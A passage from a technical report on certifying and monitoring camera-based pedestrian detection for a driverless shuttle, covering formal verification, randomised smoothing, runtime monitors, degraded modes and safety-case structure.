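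Ghalan and colleagues say these intermediate peaks explain why the car left its lane in both cases. That explanation is doubtful because the car failed in full fog and full low sun, where the calculated change was within the limit. The calculation may have missed these failures because it averages over the whole route, so small errors elsewhere can mask a large error on one bend. The researchers haven't yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths, which would show whether the predicted failures are real. For the shuttle, the limit should apply to each encounter.

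Blending also only approximates weather. When fog with 50 m visibility is blended in at half strength, a pedestrian 17.7 m away keeps 67% of their contrast, as they would in real fog with 134 m visibility. But an object 50 m away keeps 52% of its contrast in the blend and only 33% in that real fog. A blend of day and night looks more like a double exposure than dusk, because headlights and shadows appear at partial strength.

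A more physical formula doesn't necessarily solve this. Ghalan and colleagues first tried the standard fog equation, which matched the simulator's road images fairly well. But the network reacted much more strongly to the calculated fog than to the rendered fog, so they abandoned the equation. The shuttle team should therefore check how the detector reacts, not only how the images look. Ghalan and colleagues also left out rain, because its random movement can't be represented as a change between two fixed images.

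### People, obstacles and a moved camera

To model obstacles, Luo and Liu inserted people and vehicles into pictures of the parked aircraft and verified the network's output for every mixture of the original image and up to four altered ones. The network received 64-by-64-pixel images. The table shows the results for one inserted object that didn't overlap the aircraft. The tolerance is for the aircraft's estimated position, and the testing column gives the share of images that passed with 100 random mixtures.

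| Tolerance: rotation; position along each axis | Proved | Passed testing |
|---|---|---|
| 10°; 4, 4 and 20 m | 99.5% | 100% |
| 5°; 2, 2 and 10 m | 99.0% | 100% |
| 2°; 0.8, 0.8 and 4 m | 71.6% | 100% |
| 1°; 0.4, 0.4 and 2 m | 10.3% | 88.7% |

At the strictest tolerance, only 97 of the 200 original images gave results accurate enough to include in the calculation, so the 10.3% is ten images. The shuttle's limits of 1 m in distance and 0.3 m sideways are even stricter, though the camera and task are different.

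Luo and Liu attribute the gap between proof and testing to loose bounds. That is probably the main cause, but the tests, which used 100 random mixtures, could also have missed a few real failures. Objects that overlapped the aircraft made verification harder. With four such objects and the widest tolerance, all images passed testing, but the method verified only 52% of them. This matters for the shuttle because parked cars and other people often hide part of a pedestrian.

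Blending also produces unrealistic intermediate images of a moving object. An equal blend of a scene with and without a person shows a half-transparent person. If the person is on the left in one image and on the right in the other, the blend shows two faint people. Verifying the detector on these blends doesn't show that it would find someone walking from one position to the other.

Camera movement poses the same problem. One VNN-COMP benchmark, MetaRoom, calculates the lowest and highest value each pixel can take as a camera moves through a room. The best tools proved 93 of 100 statements and found counterexamples to 6. But the benchmark's examples of the movements it covers are only 0.00001 m and 0.00025 degrees. At 17.7 m, the shuttle's position allowance permits a vertical camera tilt of 0.18 degrees, 720 times the example rotation. The counterexamples also may not be real camera views,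 because the benchmark lets each pixel vary separately within its range.

Each proof can cover only a small camera movement because pixels at the edge of an object change quickly. If the pedestrian and background differ by 40 brightness levels, shifting the edge by a twentieth of a pixel changes a pixel's value by about 2 levels. On the shuttle's camera, a rotation of roughly 0.007 degrees causes that shift. If each proof could handle changes of 2 levels either way, covering tilts from −0.18 to 0.18 degrees would take about 25 proofs, or about two hours per image at five minutes per proof. Covering rotation about all three axes would take 25³ = 15,625 proofs and 54 days. The true box also moves with the camera, so each proof needs its own target box.

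An image generator can describe more complicated changes with a few numbers, which keeps the set of images small. In another VNN-COMP benchmark, one network draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates that distance from the picture. Five numbers control the distance and surroundings. The two leading tools settled 20 of 21 statements, 12 of them by finding counterexamples. However, a proof covers only what the generator draws, so it doesn't cover a child behind a parked car if the generator never draws one.

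The shuttle team could start with changes it can reproduce exactly while the vehicle is parked. It could place a dummy in front of the camera, record a clean image, then dim the lights or put mud on the lens and record another. Nothing else would have moved, so the blends between the two images would be a reasonable perturbation set. The team should also photograph several intermediate levels and check that the detector responds to them as it does to the blends. It could then try to prove that a small detector still draws a box around the dummy for every blend. If the full network is too large for this, randomised smoothing can give a statistical guarantee by sampling noisy copies of an image.

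## Certifying robustness by sampling noise

Randomised smoothing can give a robustness guarantee for a network that is too large for an exact proof. The team adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and uses the spread of the results to calculate limits on the output for every image within a certain distance of the original. Because these limits come from a sample, they have a small chance of being wrong, which the team sets in advance. They also apply only to a "smoothed" network, whose output is the majority vote or the median over the noisy copies.

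### How noise gives a guarantee

Take a network that only decides whether an image contains a pedestrian. The team adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, and the smoothed network gives the answer that most copies produce. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes the standard result, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published in 2019. For a yes-or-no question, the answer stays the same for every image within a distance of

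R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where p is the share of noisy copies with the winning answer. Φ⁻¹ converts this share into a number of standard deviations, which is 0 for 50%, 1 for 84.1% and 2 for 97.7%. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all colour values.

Suppose 84.1% of the copies give "yes". Changing the original image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. In the worst case, all the "no" images lie beyond a straight boundary one standard deviation (σ) from the original image, and the change moves the cloud directly towards it. A change of size σ then puts the boundary through the middle of the cloud and ties the vote, so any smaller change leaves "yes" in the majority.

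The team can only estimate p from the copies it runs. If all 1,000 copies give "yes", the formula for clean test runs gives 95% confidence that p is above 99.7%. With 1,000 copies, R therefore can't exceed about 2.75σ, however reliable the network is.

### Median smoothing for boxes

A detector outputs coordinates, so a majority vote doesn't work, and averaging the coordinates doesn't work well either. If the left edge of a box averages pixel 612 in an image 1,280 pixels wide, the method guarantees only that the average stays between about 190 and 1,060 for a change of size σ. The range is this wide because the method has to allow for the few copies in which the edge could be anywhere in the image.

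Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, used the median instead. For each coordinate, they sort the values from all the noisy copies and output the middle one. For any change up to size ε, this median stays between two percentiles of the sorted values:

lower percentile = Φ(−ε/σ), upper percentile = Φ(ε/σ),

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a share. When the allowed change equals the noise level, these are the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles. With 1,000 copies, the team would read off roughly the 159th and 841st values, then move outwards to allow for sampling error. For 99.999% confidence, it would use about the 110th and 890th.

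If those values are 610 and 614, the left edge can't leave that range. The lowest possible IoU then follows from the same 16 combinations of edges as in an exact proof.

The boxes also have to be in the same order in every copy. If an adult comes first in half the lists and a child in the other half, the median of the first entry mixes two people. Chiang and colleagues therefore sort the boxes by position and group them by class and by location in a 3 by 3 grid. When the detector misses someone in a copy, Chiang and colleagues fill the missing entry with an infinite value. At ε = σ, a person missing from more than 15.9% of the copies has an infinite upper limit and therefore no guarantee.

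They tested three detectors on 5,000 images from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. They used 2,000 noisy copies of each image, with noise of 0.25 and an allowed change of 0.36. These two values require the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. Certified average precision (AP) is a lower limit on AP under the worst allowed change to every image. All scores use an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Original AP | Smoothed AP | Certified AP |
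|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.66% | 31.93% | 4.21% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.28% | 30.53% | 1.67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.47% | 29.89% | 1.54% |

Smoothing lowered YOLOv3's score by a third before any attack, even though another network first removed most of the noise from each copy. Without this denoiser, smoothed AP fell by a further 20 points on average. Chiang and colleagues say the certified scores are far too low for real applications.

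The true robustness may be better than the guaranteed 4.21%. An attack on the best smoothed detector reduced its recall by only 1.1%, and the paper concludes that the guarantee is probably loose. But the attack estimated each step from only five noisy samples, so a stronger attack might reduce recall further.

These scores are from 2020, and later research has worked on each of the weaknesses. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses a newer method that removes the noise with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) derives tighter guarantees and confidence intervals for classifiers, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) aims to speed up certification. Progress on classifiers doesn't directly raise certified AP, because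 a detector's boxes still have to match across the noisy copies.

### How small the guaranteed change is

A colour image of 1,280 by 960 pixels has 3,686,400 values. If all of them change equally, a total distance of 0.36 allows each to change by

0.36 / √3,686,400 = 0.00019,

assuming that values run from 0 to 1. That is about a twentieth of one brightness level out of 255. If only the pedestrian at 17.7 m changes, each of their 1,221 colour values may change by 2.6 levels. Fog with 100 m visibility brightened that pedestrian by 58 levels in the earlier example, 22 times as much.

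Changing every value by just one level, as ordinary sensor noise could, gives a distance of 7.5. To cover that distance with 1,000 copies, the team would have to add noise with a standard deviation 2.7 times the full range from black to white, and no detector could find anything in such images. A related problem, which Yan and Yin describe as still open, is that smoothing shrinks the decision boundaries, so an image near the edge of a class can be misclassified by the vote even though the original network classified it correctly.

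Smaller images help. On a 52 by 52 pixel crop, a distance of 0.36 corresponds to one brightness level per value.

### Moving the camera instead of changing pixels

Another option is to randomise something with fewer dimensions than the image, such as the camera's position. In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) randomised the rotation and shift of flat images. Rotating an image by 10 degrees and then by 5 doesn't give exactly the same pixels as rotating it by 15, because the software interpolates and rounds each time. They had to calculate a limit on this error before they could give a guarantee.

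In *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) randomised the camera's position and angle in three dimensions. They simulated 20 household objects, each on a small table in an otherwise empty room, and stored the room as a cloud of coloured points 2.5 mm apart. For each random camera position, the software projected the points into a new image and a classifier named the object. The noise and the guarantee are therefore measured in metres or degrees, so the number of pixels no longer matters.

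The smoothed classifier was provably correct, with high confidence, for 81.7% of test images under movements of up to 0.1 m towards or away from the object. The share also stayed above 80% for rotations of up to 7 degrees around the viewing direction. The exact proofs on the MetaRoom benchmark, which uses the same kind of scene, covered movements of, for example, 0.00001 m, which is one ten-thousandth of 0.1 m.

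This is a large gain, but the task is easier than the shuttle's because the classifier only has to name an object, not locate it. The smoothed classifier also needs the point cloud to create its images, and the shuttle has no such model of a street with people walking through it. *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2024) reduces the number of projections by smoothing in the image instead. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) still calls robustness to camera motion an open problem and offers exact bounds only for mostly flat scenes, such as road markings and signs.

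*Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* argues that guarantees based on sampling aren't good enough for safety-critical use, because some will be false. At 99.9% confidence, up to about 30 of 30,000 guarantees could be false. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because if all the noisy copies agree, raising the confidence to 99.999% takes only two thirds more copies and reduces the 30 to 0.3.

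### Cameras combined with lidar

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended median smoothing to detectors that use a camera and a lidar together. It certified detection of a single car ahead while the car turned by up to 30 degrees either way or its distance varied between 10 and 15 m. Each test used 62 scenes from the CARLA simulator, with different car colours and with or without buildings and pedestrians. The camera images measured only 64 by 87 pixels.

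Turning a car changes far too many pixels for one guarantee to cover. Huang and colleagues therefore divided the 60 degrees into 600 steps and took 1,000 noisy samples at each. The guarantee at each step only has to reach the next one, so they replaced ε/σ in the percentile formula with

√(Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ²),

where Mₓ and Mₚ limit how far any image and lidar scan in the range can be from those at the nearest step, and σₓ and σₚ are the noise levels for the two sensors. To calculate these limits, they assume that the change within a step is never larger than the change between its ends. They checked this by experiment but didn't prove it.

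All the detectors were trained on noisy data and found the car in every unaltered scene. The table gives the percentage of scenes with a guarantee at 95% confidence. "Detected" means a confidence score of at least 0.8, and the IoU is for three-dimensional boxes.

| Detector | Sensors | Turning: detected | Turning: IoU at least 0.5 | Distance: detected | Distance: IoU at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
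| MonoCon | camera | 75.8 | 0 | 27.4 | 0 |
| SECOND | lidar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CLOCs | both | 50.0 | 53.2 | 61.3 | 48.4 |
| FocalsConv | both | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the version published in 2025, Huang and colleagues highlight guaranteed detection in every scene and a guaranteed IoU in 53% of scenes for the turning car. FocalsConv achieved the first result and CLOCs the second, but no detector achieved both. Adding a sensor didn't always help, since the camera-only detector had more guaranteed detections of the turning car than CLOCs did. More seriously for the shuttle, none of these guarantees covers a pedestrian.

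### Sampling for segmentation networks

A segmentation network assigns a class, such as road or person, to every pixel. Smoothing is harder here because hundreds of thousands of pixels need a guarantee at once. In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) instead sample the original network's outputs. They run the network on 4,000 randomly changed copies of an image and enclose the outputs in a geometric shape. They then use 8,000 further samples to enlarge the shape by a margin, calculated as in conformal prediction. A pixel counts as robust if its class stays the same everywhere in the enlarged shape.

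The result covers at least 99.9% of random changes, with 99.7% confidence. The calculation took 18.3 minutes on average for a street-scene network with 960 by 720 pixel images. A simpler version with 921 samples and 99% coverage took 3.5 minutes for a network with 66 million parameters and 2,048 by 1,024 pixel images.

On the larger network, the method left less than 0.1% of pixels without a guarantee, compared with 5% to 39% for two smoothing methods at the same distances. But the smoothing methods cover even the worst change within the distance, while this method covers only changes drawn at random, so it could miss a harmful change that almost never appears in the sample. The method suits sensor noise better than deliberate attacks, because sensor noise is random and the shuttle team can measure it with a parked camera. Another advantage is that it applies to the network that goes into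 the vehicle.

### Cost and use on the shuttle

At 50 ms per run, processing 1,000 noisy copies of an image takes 50 s, during which the shuttle would travel 417 m at full speed. Huang and colleagues point out that certification happens before deployment and say the smoothed detector then runs efficiently. But it still needs several copies per frame, and running ten of them one after another would take 500 ms, the shuttle's entire allowance from exposure to full braking.

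Certifying one image from each of 30,000 encounters offline would take a manageable 17 days on one computer, or about four hours on 100. But the guarantees don't apply if the shuttle then drives with the original detector. The smoothed detector never uses the clean image, so it can find a person whom the original detector misses in that image.

COMMIT shows that results for smoothed and unsmoothed detectors can differ widely. When the car turned by up to 30 degrees, smoothed CLOCs had guaranteed detection in 50% of scenes, while the unsmoothed version detected the car at every tested angle in only 3%. For turns of up to 20 degrees, the figures were 50% for the smoothed version and 100% for the unsmoothed one. Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN also scored higher than YOLOv3 before smoothing but lower afterwards, so certified scores are a poor basis for choosing which detector to install.

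The team can still use the noisy copies to look for weak spots. If a pedestrian disappears from many copies, or the edges of their box vary widely, the team can stage similar encounters and test the original detector on them. Smoothing might also work on board while the shuttle is stationary. A small network that takes 1 ms to check a crop of the area in front of the bumper could process 1,000 noisy copies of one crop in a second before the shuttle moves off, and the guarantee would then apply to the network in use.

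When a change has only one parameter, such as the angle of a car, it is better to start by testing the original detector in fine steps. Huang and colleagues used steps of 0.01 degrees. At 50 ms per run, this would take about five minutes per scene, while the 600,000 noisy samples would take more than eight hours. The detector could still fail between two steps, but the results would apply to the network that drives the shuttle.

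## Checking the system while it drives

Tests and proofs cover only stated conditions, and the shuttle will eventually meet others. A limit derived from 30,000 encounters with clean lenses doesn't apply to muddy lenses, and no test set includes every costume people wear at carnival. The vehicle also changes as mounts loosen and lenses get scratched. While the vehicle drives, a runtime monitor checks whether perception can be trusted and, if it can't, triggers a response such as slowing down.

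In conventional engineering, a monitor can enforce simple rules, such as a maximum brake temperature. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that rules about the values inside a neural network reveal little about safety, so many monitors for networks learn statistical patterns of failure instead. These monitors can also fail, so the team has to test them like any other learned component.

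### Lens dirt and image quality

The simplest monitors measure brightness, contrast, sharpness and the share of saturated pixels in each part of the image. They detect glare, darkness and a defocused lens, but they don't detect when the network misses a person in a clear image.

Dirt needs its own monitor because surround-view cameras are exposed on the outside of the car, while an ordinary front camera sits behind the windscreen. Ravi Kumar and colleagues describe cleaning systems that use water spray or ultrasound. They say that even if a car has no cleaning system, its software has to detect dirt so that it can rely less on the affected part of the image.

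Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, trained networks to sort each pixel of WoodScape's fisheye images into four classes, from clear to opaque. The best network in their main comparison got 94.0% of pixels right. They also found that the dataset's original split put frames from the same short sequence into both the training and test sets, so they made a new split. About 685 images had plainly wrong labels, and about 1,900 had ambiguous or inconsistent ones. They corrected for this only in the training data, so the 94.0% partly measures agreement with faulty labels.

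Pixel accuracy is also the wrong measure for the shuttle, because a monitor could miss a 40-pixel spot, large enough to hide an adult at 17.7 m, and still classify 99.9% of pixels correctly. The team should count how many spots above its pass limit the monitor misses and record where they are in the image. Dirt stays in the same place in the image while the street moves past, so the monitor can combine images from several seconds of driving to find it, but not when the shuttle first sets off in the morning.

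### Calibration drift

A calibration monitor checks whether the cameras still point where the software assumes. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) lists vibration, repeated heating and cooling, and mounting tolerances as causes of drift.

In *Cal or No Cal?*, Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues (2025) trained a network to judge whether lidar points projected onto a camera image line up with it. On recordings from KITTI, a public driving dataset with ordinary cameras, the network detected 98% of artificial rotations between 0.5 and 1 degree, with no false alarms reported. It detected only 88% to 93% of errors in the lens parameters, a type of error it hadn't seen in training.

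These results are good, but the shuttle needs a check that detects smaller rotations. The training data counted rotations of up to 0.3 degrees as correct calibration. If the shuttle's front camera tilted by that much, the software could overestimate the distance to a pedestrian 17.7 m away by about 1.8 m, which exceeds the 1 m limit.

Normal suspension movement makes small drifts in camera angle hard to find. In one example from *A 2.5D Vehicle Odometry Estimation for Vision Applications* (2021), this movement tilted the front fisheye camera by 1.4 degrees and the rear one by 1.6, at least seven times the shuttle's allowance of 0.18 degrees. A monitor can find a bent bracket by averaging out the movement over several minutes. The software can't wait that long to estimate the vehicle's position, so it needs suspension sensors or another way to correct each frame.

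A car can check its camera calibration without lidar by comparing overlapping views. *Automatic Surround Camera Calibration Method in Road Scene for Self-driving Car* (2023) aligns neighbouring images and can correct errors of up to 3 degrees, but its developers still want to improve it for surfaces with little texture. Comparing cameras also can't reveal a movement they all share. For example, if passengers crowd into the back and the car's whole body tilts, the four images still agree with each other.

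A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one has moved. *FlowCalib* (2026) addresses this for lidar by checking how stationary objects appear to move past the vehicle. Automatic correction is also risky, because software that misclassifies a lens fault as a rotation may "correct" a camera that was pointing the right way. It is safer for the vehicle to slow down first and accept a correction only after an independent check.

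### Unfamiliar inputs and uncertainty

Unfamiliar-input detection, also called out-of-distribution detection, measures how much an image differs from the training data. One common method records the network's internal values for each training image, then calculates the distance from a new image's values to the nearest recorded ones. A large distance might indicate an unusual vehicle or a snowstorm.

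But detectors also miss people in familiar scenes. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested whether three such methods could predict when a detector would miss someone in everyday photographs. The methods were scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad image gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one. Chance gives 50%, and the methods reached 52% to 54%.

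Zimmermann and colleagues then trained a monitor on examples of the detector's own failures. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with those of a large general-purpose vision network. Its AUROC was 93%. They set its threshold to reject about 5% of good images. In the images it accepted, the detector found 84.5% of people, compared with 64.3% in all images.

The gain was smaller in rain, snow and fog, where the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85% for unfamiliar kinds of image too, but its results table gives an average of 34.2% for them, against 29.1% without the monitor. The second network also adds a lot of computation, and the paper doesn't report its running time.

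Other methods look for unfamiliar objects within an image. When the familiar objects came from a driving dataset and the threshold was set to accept 95% of them, the method in *RUNA* (2025) mistook 10% of unfamiliar objects for familiar ones on one test set and 17% on another. A monitor that checks only the detector's boxes can't flag a person the detector didn't draw a box around.

Uncertainty estimates also cover only objects the detector has found. They use the detector's confidence score, or the disagreement between several separately trained networks, to flag uncertain detections such as a half-hidden cyclist. Conformal prediction can turn these scores into margins, but still only for detected objects.

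Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested how well a lidar detector's confidence scores reveal missed objects on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. They counted a frame as bad if the detector missed any road user in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide ahead of the car. The highest confidence score in the frame identified bad frames worse than chance, with an AUROC of 44%, probably because crowded frames contain more people to miss but also more objects that are easy to detect.

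Their own monitor, which uses the detector's internal values from four frames spanning 1.5 seconds, reached 70%. Its false-alarm rate depends on how many bad frames it has to catch.

| Bad frames caught | Good frames with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 99% | at least 92% |

At the 95% setting and two frames a second, the monitor would raise about 4,600 false alarms an hour. Yatbaz and colleagues present it as a lightweight supporting signal, which seems right, since no vehicle could stop at every alarm.

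Camera-based monitors may do better, but the published results are incomplete. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, tested a similar monitor with two camera detectors on KITTI and BDD100K, another driving dataset. It failed to flag between 3% and 21% of the frames in which the detector had missed something. They don't report how often it raised an alarm on good frames. The 3% came from the combination with the lowest AUROC, 72%, so there were probably many false alarms. A supplier's figure for the share of failures caught is incomplete without the false-alarm rate.

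### Consistency over time and between cameras

A consistency monitor checks for implausible changes between frames, such as a person vanishing or jumping several metres. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes one monitor that flags objects that repeatedly appear and disappear, and another that learns which bounding-box sizes are normal in each part of the image. In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021), plausibility checks caught over 95% of brief position errors larger than 0.4 m. They did less well on lasting errors, because an object that is consistently 1 m out of place still appears to move normally.

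These checks have to work quickly. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stopped car after nine missed frames in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. At 30 frames a second, those 14 frames would last less than half a second. A monitor that looks for flickering detections also can't help a person the detector has never found, because there is no detection to flicker.

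Overlapping fisheye views can reveal some of these people. The software takes a pedestrian's position from the front camera, calculates where they should appear in the left camera and looks for a matching box. *Failing to Learn* (2017) used this idea with a pair of ordinary cameras. The comparison can expose a miss by one camera, a dirty lens or a camera that has moved. A parked car that hides the pedestrian from only one camera causes a false alarm unless the software allows for it.

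The check is weakest straight ahead of the shuttle, where a pedestrian is in the outermost five degrees of each side camera's view. It also can't reveal a person the detector misses in both images.

Overlapping camera views help after a camera fails. In the simulated tests in *Exploring Surround-View Fisheye Camera 3D Object Detection*, the pinhole detectors lost 59% and 71% of their mAP when the front and rear cameras were removed, at least twice the share that the corresponding fisheye detectors lost. The views from the shuttle's 190-degree lenses would overlap less than those from the simulated 220-degree lenses.

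### Radar, lidar and ultrasound

A cross-sensor monitor compares the space the cameras report as free with what another type of sensor measures. If lidar returns points from a spot 8 m ahead and the cameras report that spot as free, one of them is wrong. This check can catch a person the detector missed, so it is more useful than another confidence score.

Each sensor has gaps. Radar works in the dark but may receive only a weak echo from a pedestrian, and lidar struggles in heavy fog. Ultrasonic sensors reach only a few metres and can't distinguish a child from a bollard, but that distinction hardly matters before the shuttle moves off, because it should wait for any object against the bumper. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) notes that different types of sensor overlap but aren't equivalent, and that sensing can become insufficient in one region while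 remaining available elsewhere. The team should therefore list, for each sector, which sensors could detect an object that a camera misses.

Hidden objects also limit this check. The sensor comparison in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* caught only about 90% of position errors at a simulated junction, where some objects blocked the sensor's view of others.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues that merging camera, radar and lidar data into one channel gives overlap but no independence, because the result relies on all of them working. It proposes instead that separate groups of sensors each produce a complete list of obstacles. With two such lists, the shuttle could brake if either contains someone in its path, but it would also brake for phantom obstacles in either.

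### Missed faults against needless stops

Lowering a monitor's alarm threshold catches more faults but also causes more needless stops of the shuttle. Suppose the monitor makes one check per second, or 3,600 an hour, and a real perception fault occurs once every 10 hours. Suppose also that one in 10,000 unnoticed faults seriously injures someone, as does one in 100,000 needless stops. These numbers and the error rates in the table are invented.

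| Faults missed | False alarms per check | Needless stops per hour | Injuries from missed faults, per million hours | Injuries from needless stops, per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 36 | 0.1 | 360 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 3.6 | 1 | 36 |
| 30% | 1 in 20,000 | 0.18 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0036 | 5 | 0.04 |

Without a monitor, there would be 10 injuries per million hours. The two most sensitive settings are therefore worse than having no monitor, even though they catch the most faults. The best of the four settings misses 30% of faults.

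The team could require alarms in three consecutive checks before the shuttle stops. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce the 36 needless stops an hour in the first row to one every 280 hours. But a shadow that causes one false alarm will often still be there a second later. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of continuing at the next check, 4.5 needless stops an hour remain. Waiting for two further checks also takes two seconds, during which the shuttle travels 17 m. This delay is acceptable for dirt that builds up slowly but not for a child who has just stepped out.

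If an alarm only makes the shuttle slow down gently, a false alarm does much less harm, so the team can set a more sensitive threshold.

Testing a monitor can take far fewer cases than testing the detector. If the monitor catches 29 independent faults in a row, the team has 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 10% of such faults. Mud and tilted cameras are easy to stage, but real cases in which the detector misses a pedestrian are much harder to collect and become rarer as the detector improves.

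### How much a second channel helps

Suppose two perception channels each miss 1 in 1,000 people. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person in

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001,

or one in a million encounters. Now suppose 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both. The joint rate becomes

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051,

or about 1 in 20,000. The shared causes account for 98% of it. This would meet the shuttle's general limit of 1 in 10,000 but not the limit of 1 in 100,000 for people against the bodywork.

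Four cameras of one type running one network are likely to share far more than 5% of their failures. Gaps in the network's training data affect every view, so a wheelchair user it doesn't recognise in one view may also be missed in the next. The lenses all blur towards the edge, rain and road spray can reach several of them at once, and low sun can blind two adjacent cameras. A corrupted weight, a bad update or a wrong image setting affects every camera, and so does a failure of the shared computer, clock or power supply.

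Using different sensor types removes only some of these causes. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that redundancy can fail when frozen or delayed data reach the fusion software, or when calibration is wrong even though each sensor looks healthy.

Training a second network separately may not help much either. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, compared image classifiers with different designs and training data. Even for the most diverse pairs, the correlation between their errors was close to 0.60. With that correlation, two channels that each miss 1 in 1,000 would jointly miss

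0.001² + 0.60 × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.0006,

or about 1 in 1,700, so the second channel would prevent only 40% of the misses. The experiments used small pictures of things like handwritten characters, so 0.60 isn't an estimate for road cameras. It does show that separate training can't be assumed to give independence. Special training brought the average correlation down to zero but made the individual networks less accurate. Simulating different sensors reduced it more efficiently, though still not enough to match independent channels.

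Assuming that the channels are independent greatly reduces the testing required. Each channel would then need a miss rate of only 1 in 100 for a joint rate of 1 in 10,000, and about 370 encounters without a miss per channel would be enough. Without that assumption, the team has to run both channels together for the full 29,956 encounters to demonstrate the joint rate.

### Slowing down, handing over and stopping

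A degraded mode is a restricted way of driving that the shuttle uses when a monitor reports reduced perception. The simplest restriction is a lower speed. If the cameras can detect people only within 10 m instead of 17.7 m, the shuttle can still stop from 20 km/h on a wet road and keep its 2 m margin. If the detection range falls to 5 m, the speed limit is about 11 km/h. The team has to measure the detection range for each level of degradation, because a monitor's alarm doesn't supply it.

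The shuttle can also work within a smaller ODD. With mud on the left camera, it might continue straight but not turn left or pull out into traffic. With weak night vision, it could finish its trip and end service at dusk. It should return to normal driving only after the monitor has been clear for a set time. Otherwise, it may switch between normal and restricted driving at every puddle.

Keser and Knoll mention requesting human takeover as a possible response. The shuttle has no driver, so the request would go to a remote operator. If the operator needs 10 seconds to understand the scene, a shuttle at full speed travels 83 m before they can act. The operator may also be looking through the same dirty camera. A remote operator is therefore better suited to deciding whether a stationary shuttle may move off than to avoiding a collision.

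The last option is a safe stop, also called a minimal risk manoeuvre. It can be dangerous, partly because of the braking itself. Suppose a car follows one second behind at the same 30 km/h and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the shuttle brakes at 5 m/s² and the driver then brakes equally hard, the car hits the shuttle at about 23 km/h. Standing passengers may also fall, even if no car is behind.

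Braking gently at 1.5 m/s² avoids that rear-end collision, but the shuttle then travels 23 m before stopping, with unreliable perception the whole way. Hard braking makes sense if another sensor detects something ahead or the front view is lost completely. If a lens is fogging slowly, hard braking would add more risk than it removes.

Where the shuttle stops also matters. Stopping on a level crossing or just past a blind bend would be more dangerous than driving on slowly for another 50 m, and stopping in a narrow street could block an ambulance. Pulling over to the kerb clears the lane, but the shuttle may have to cross a cycle lane that the failed camera was supposed to cover. Pulling over can also be the wrong response when someone may be under the vehicle, as the Cruise collision showed. The team therefore has to mark the places on the route where the shuttle must not stop, and put enough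 sensors on a separate power supply and computer that it can still reach a better place at walking pace after a failure.

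## Building the safety case

The shuttle team now has test results, proofs about a small detector and a set of runtime monitors, but none of these alone shows that the shuttle is safe. A safety case connects them in a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in its ODD, and an assessor can check each step of that argument.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "the shuttle is acceptably safe on this route", and divides it into narrower claims until the team can support each one directly with evidence. One branch for the shuttle might end like this:

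| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | In the ODD, the system misses at most one in 10,000 people who must be found by 17.7 m |
| Argument | Enough independent encounters without a miss put an upper limit on the miss rate |
| Evidence | Records of 29,956 encounters without a miss |
| Assumptions | The encounters resemble traffic on the route, the labels include everyone, and the vehicle runs the software that the team tested |

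The safety case also needs evidence for its assumptions, such as the accuracy of the test labels. If the annotators and the detector overlook the same people, the test records won't show those misses, so the safety case has to include the team's checks on the labels.

Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format with different shapes for claims, arguments and evidence. The diagram makes it easy to spot a claim with no evidence under it, but it doesn't reveal evidence that fails to support its claim, which is the more common problem in the published cases below.

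### What the standards require

Five documents divide up the work, with some overlap.

| Document | Scope | What the shuttle team has to answer about perception |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | hardware and software faults | What happens if a bit flips in a stored weight or a camera freezes? |
| ISO 21448 | functional insufficiencies | Which conditions make a working detector miss someone, and how likely are conditions nobody has thought of? |
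| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI elements | Do the network's requirements, training data and tests fit together? |
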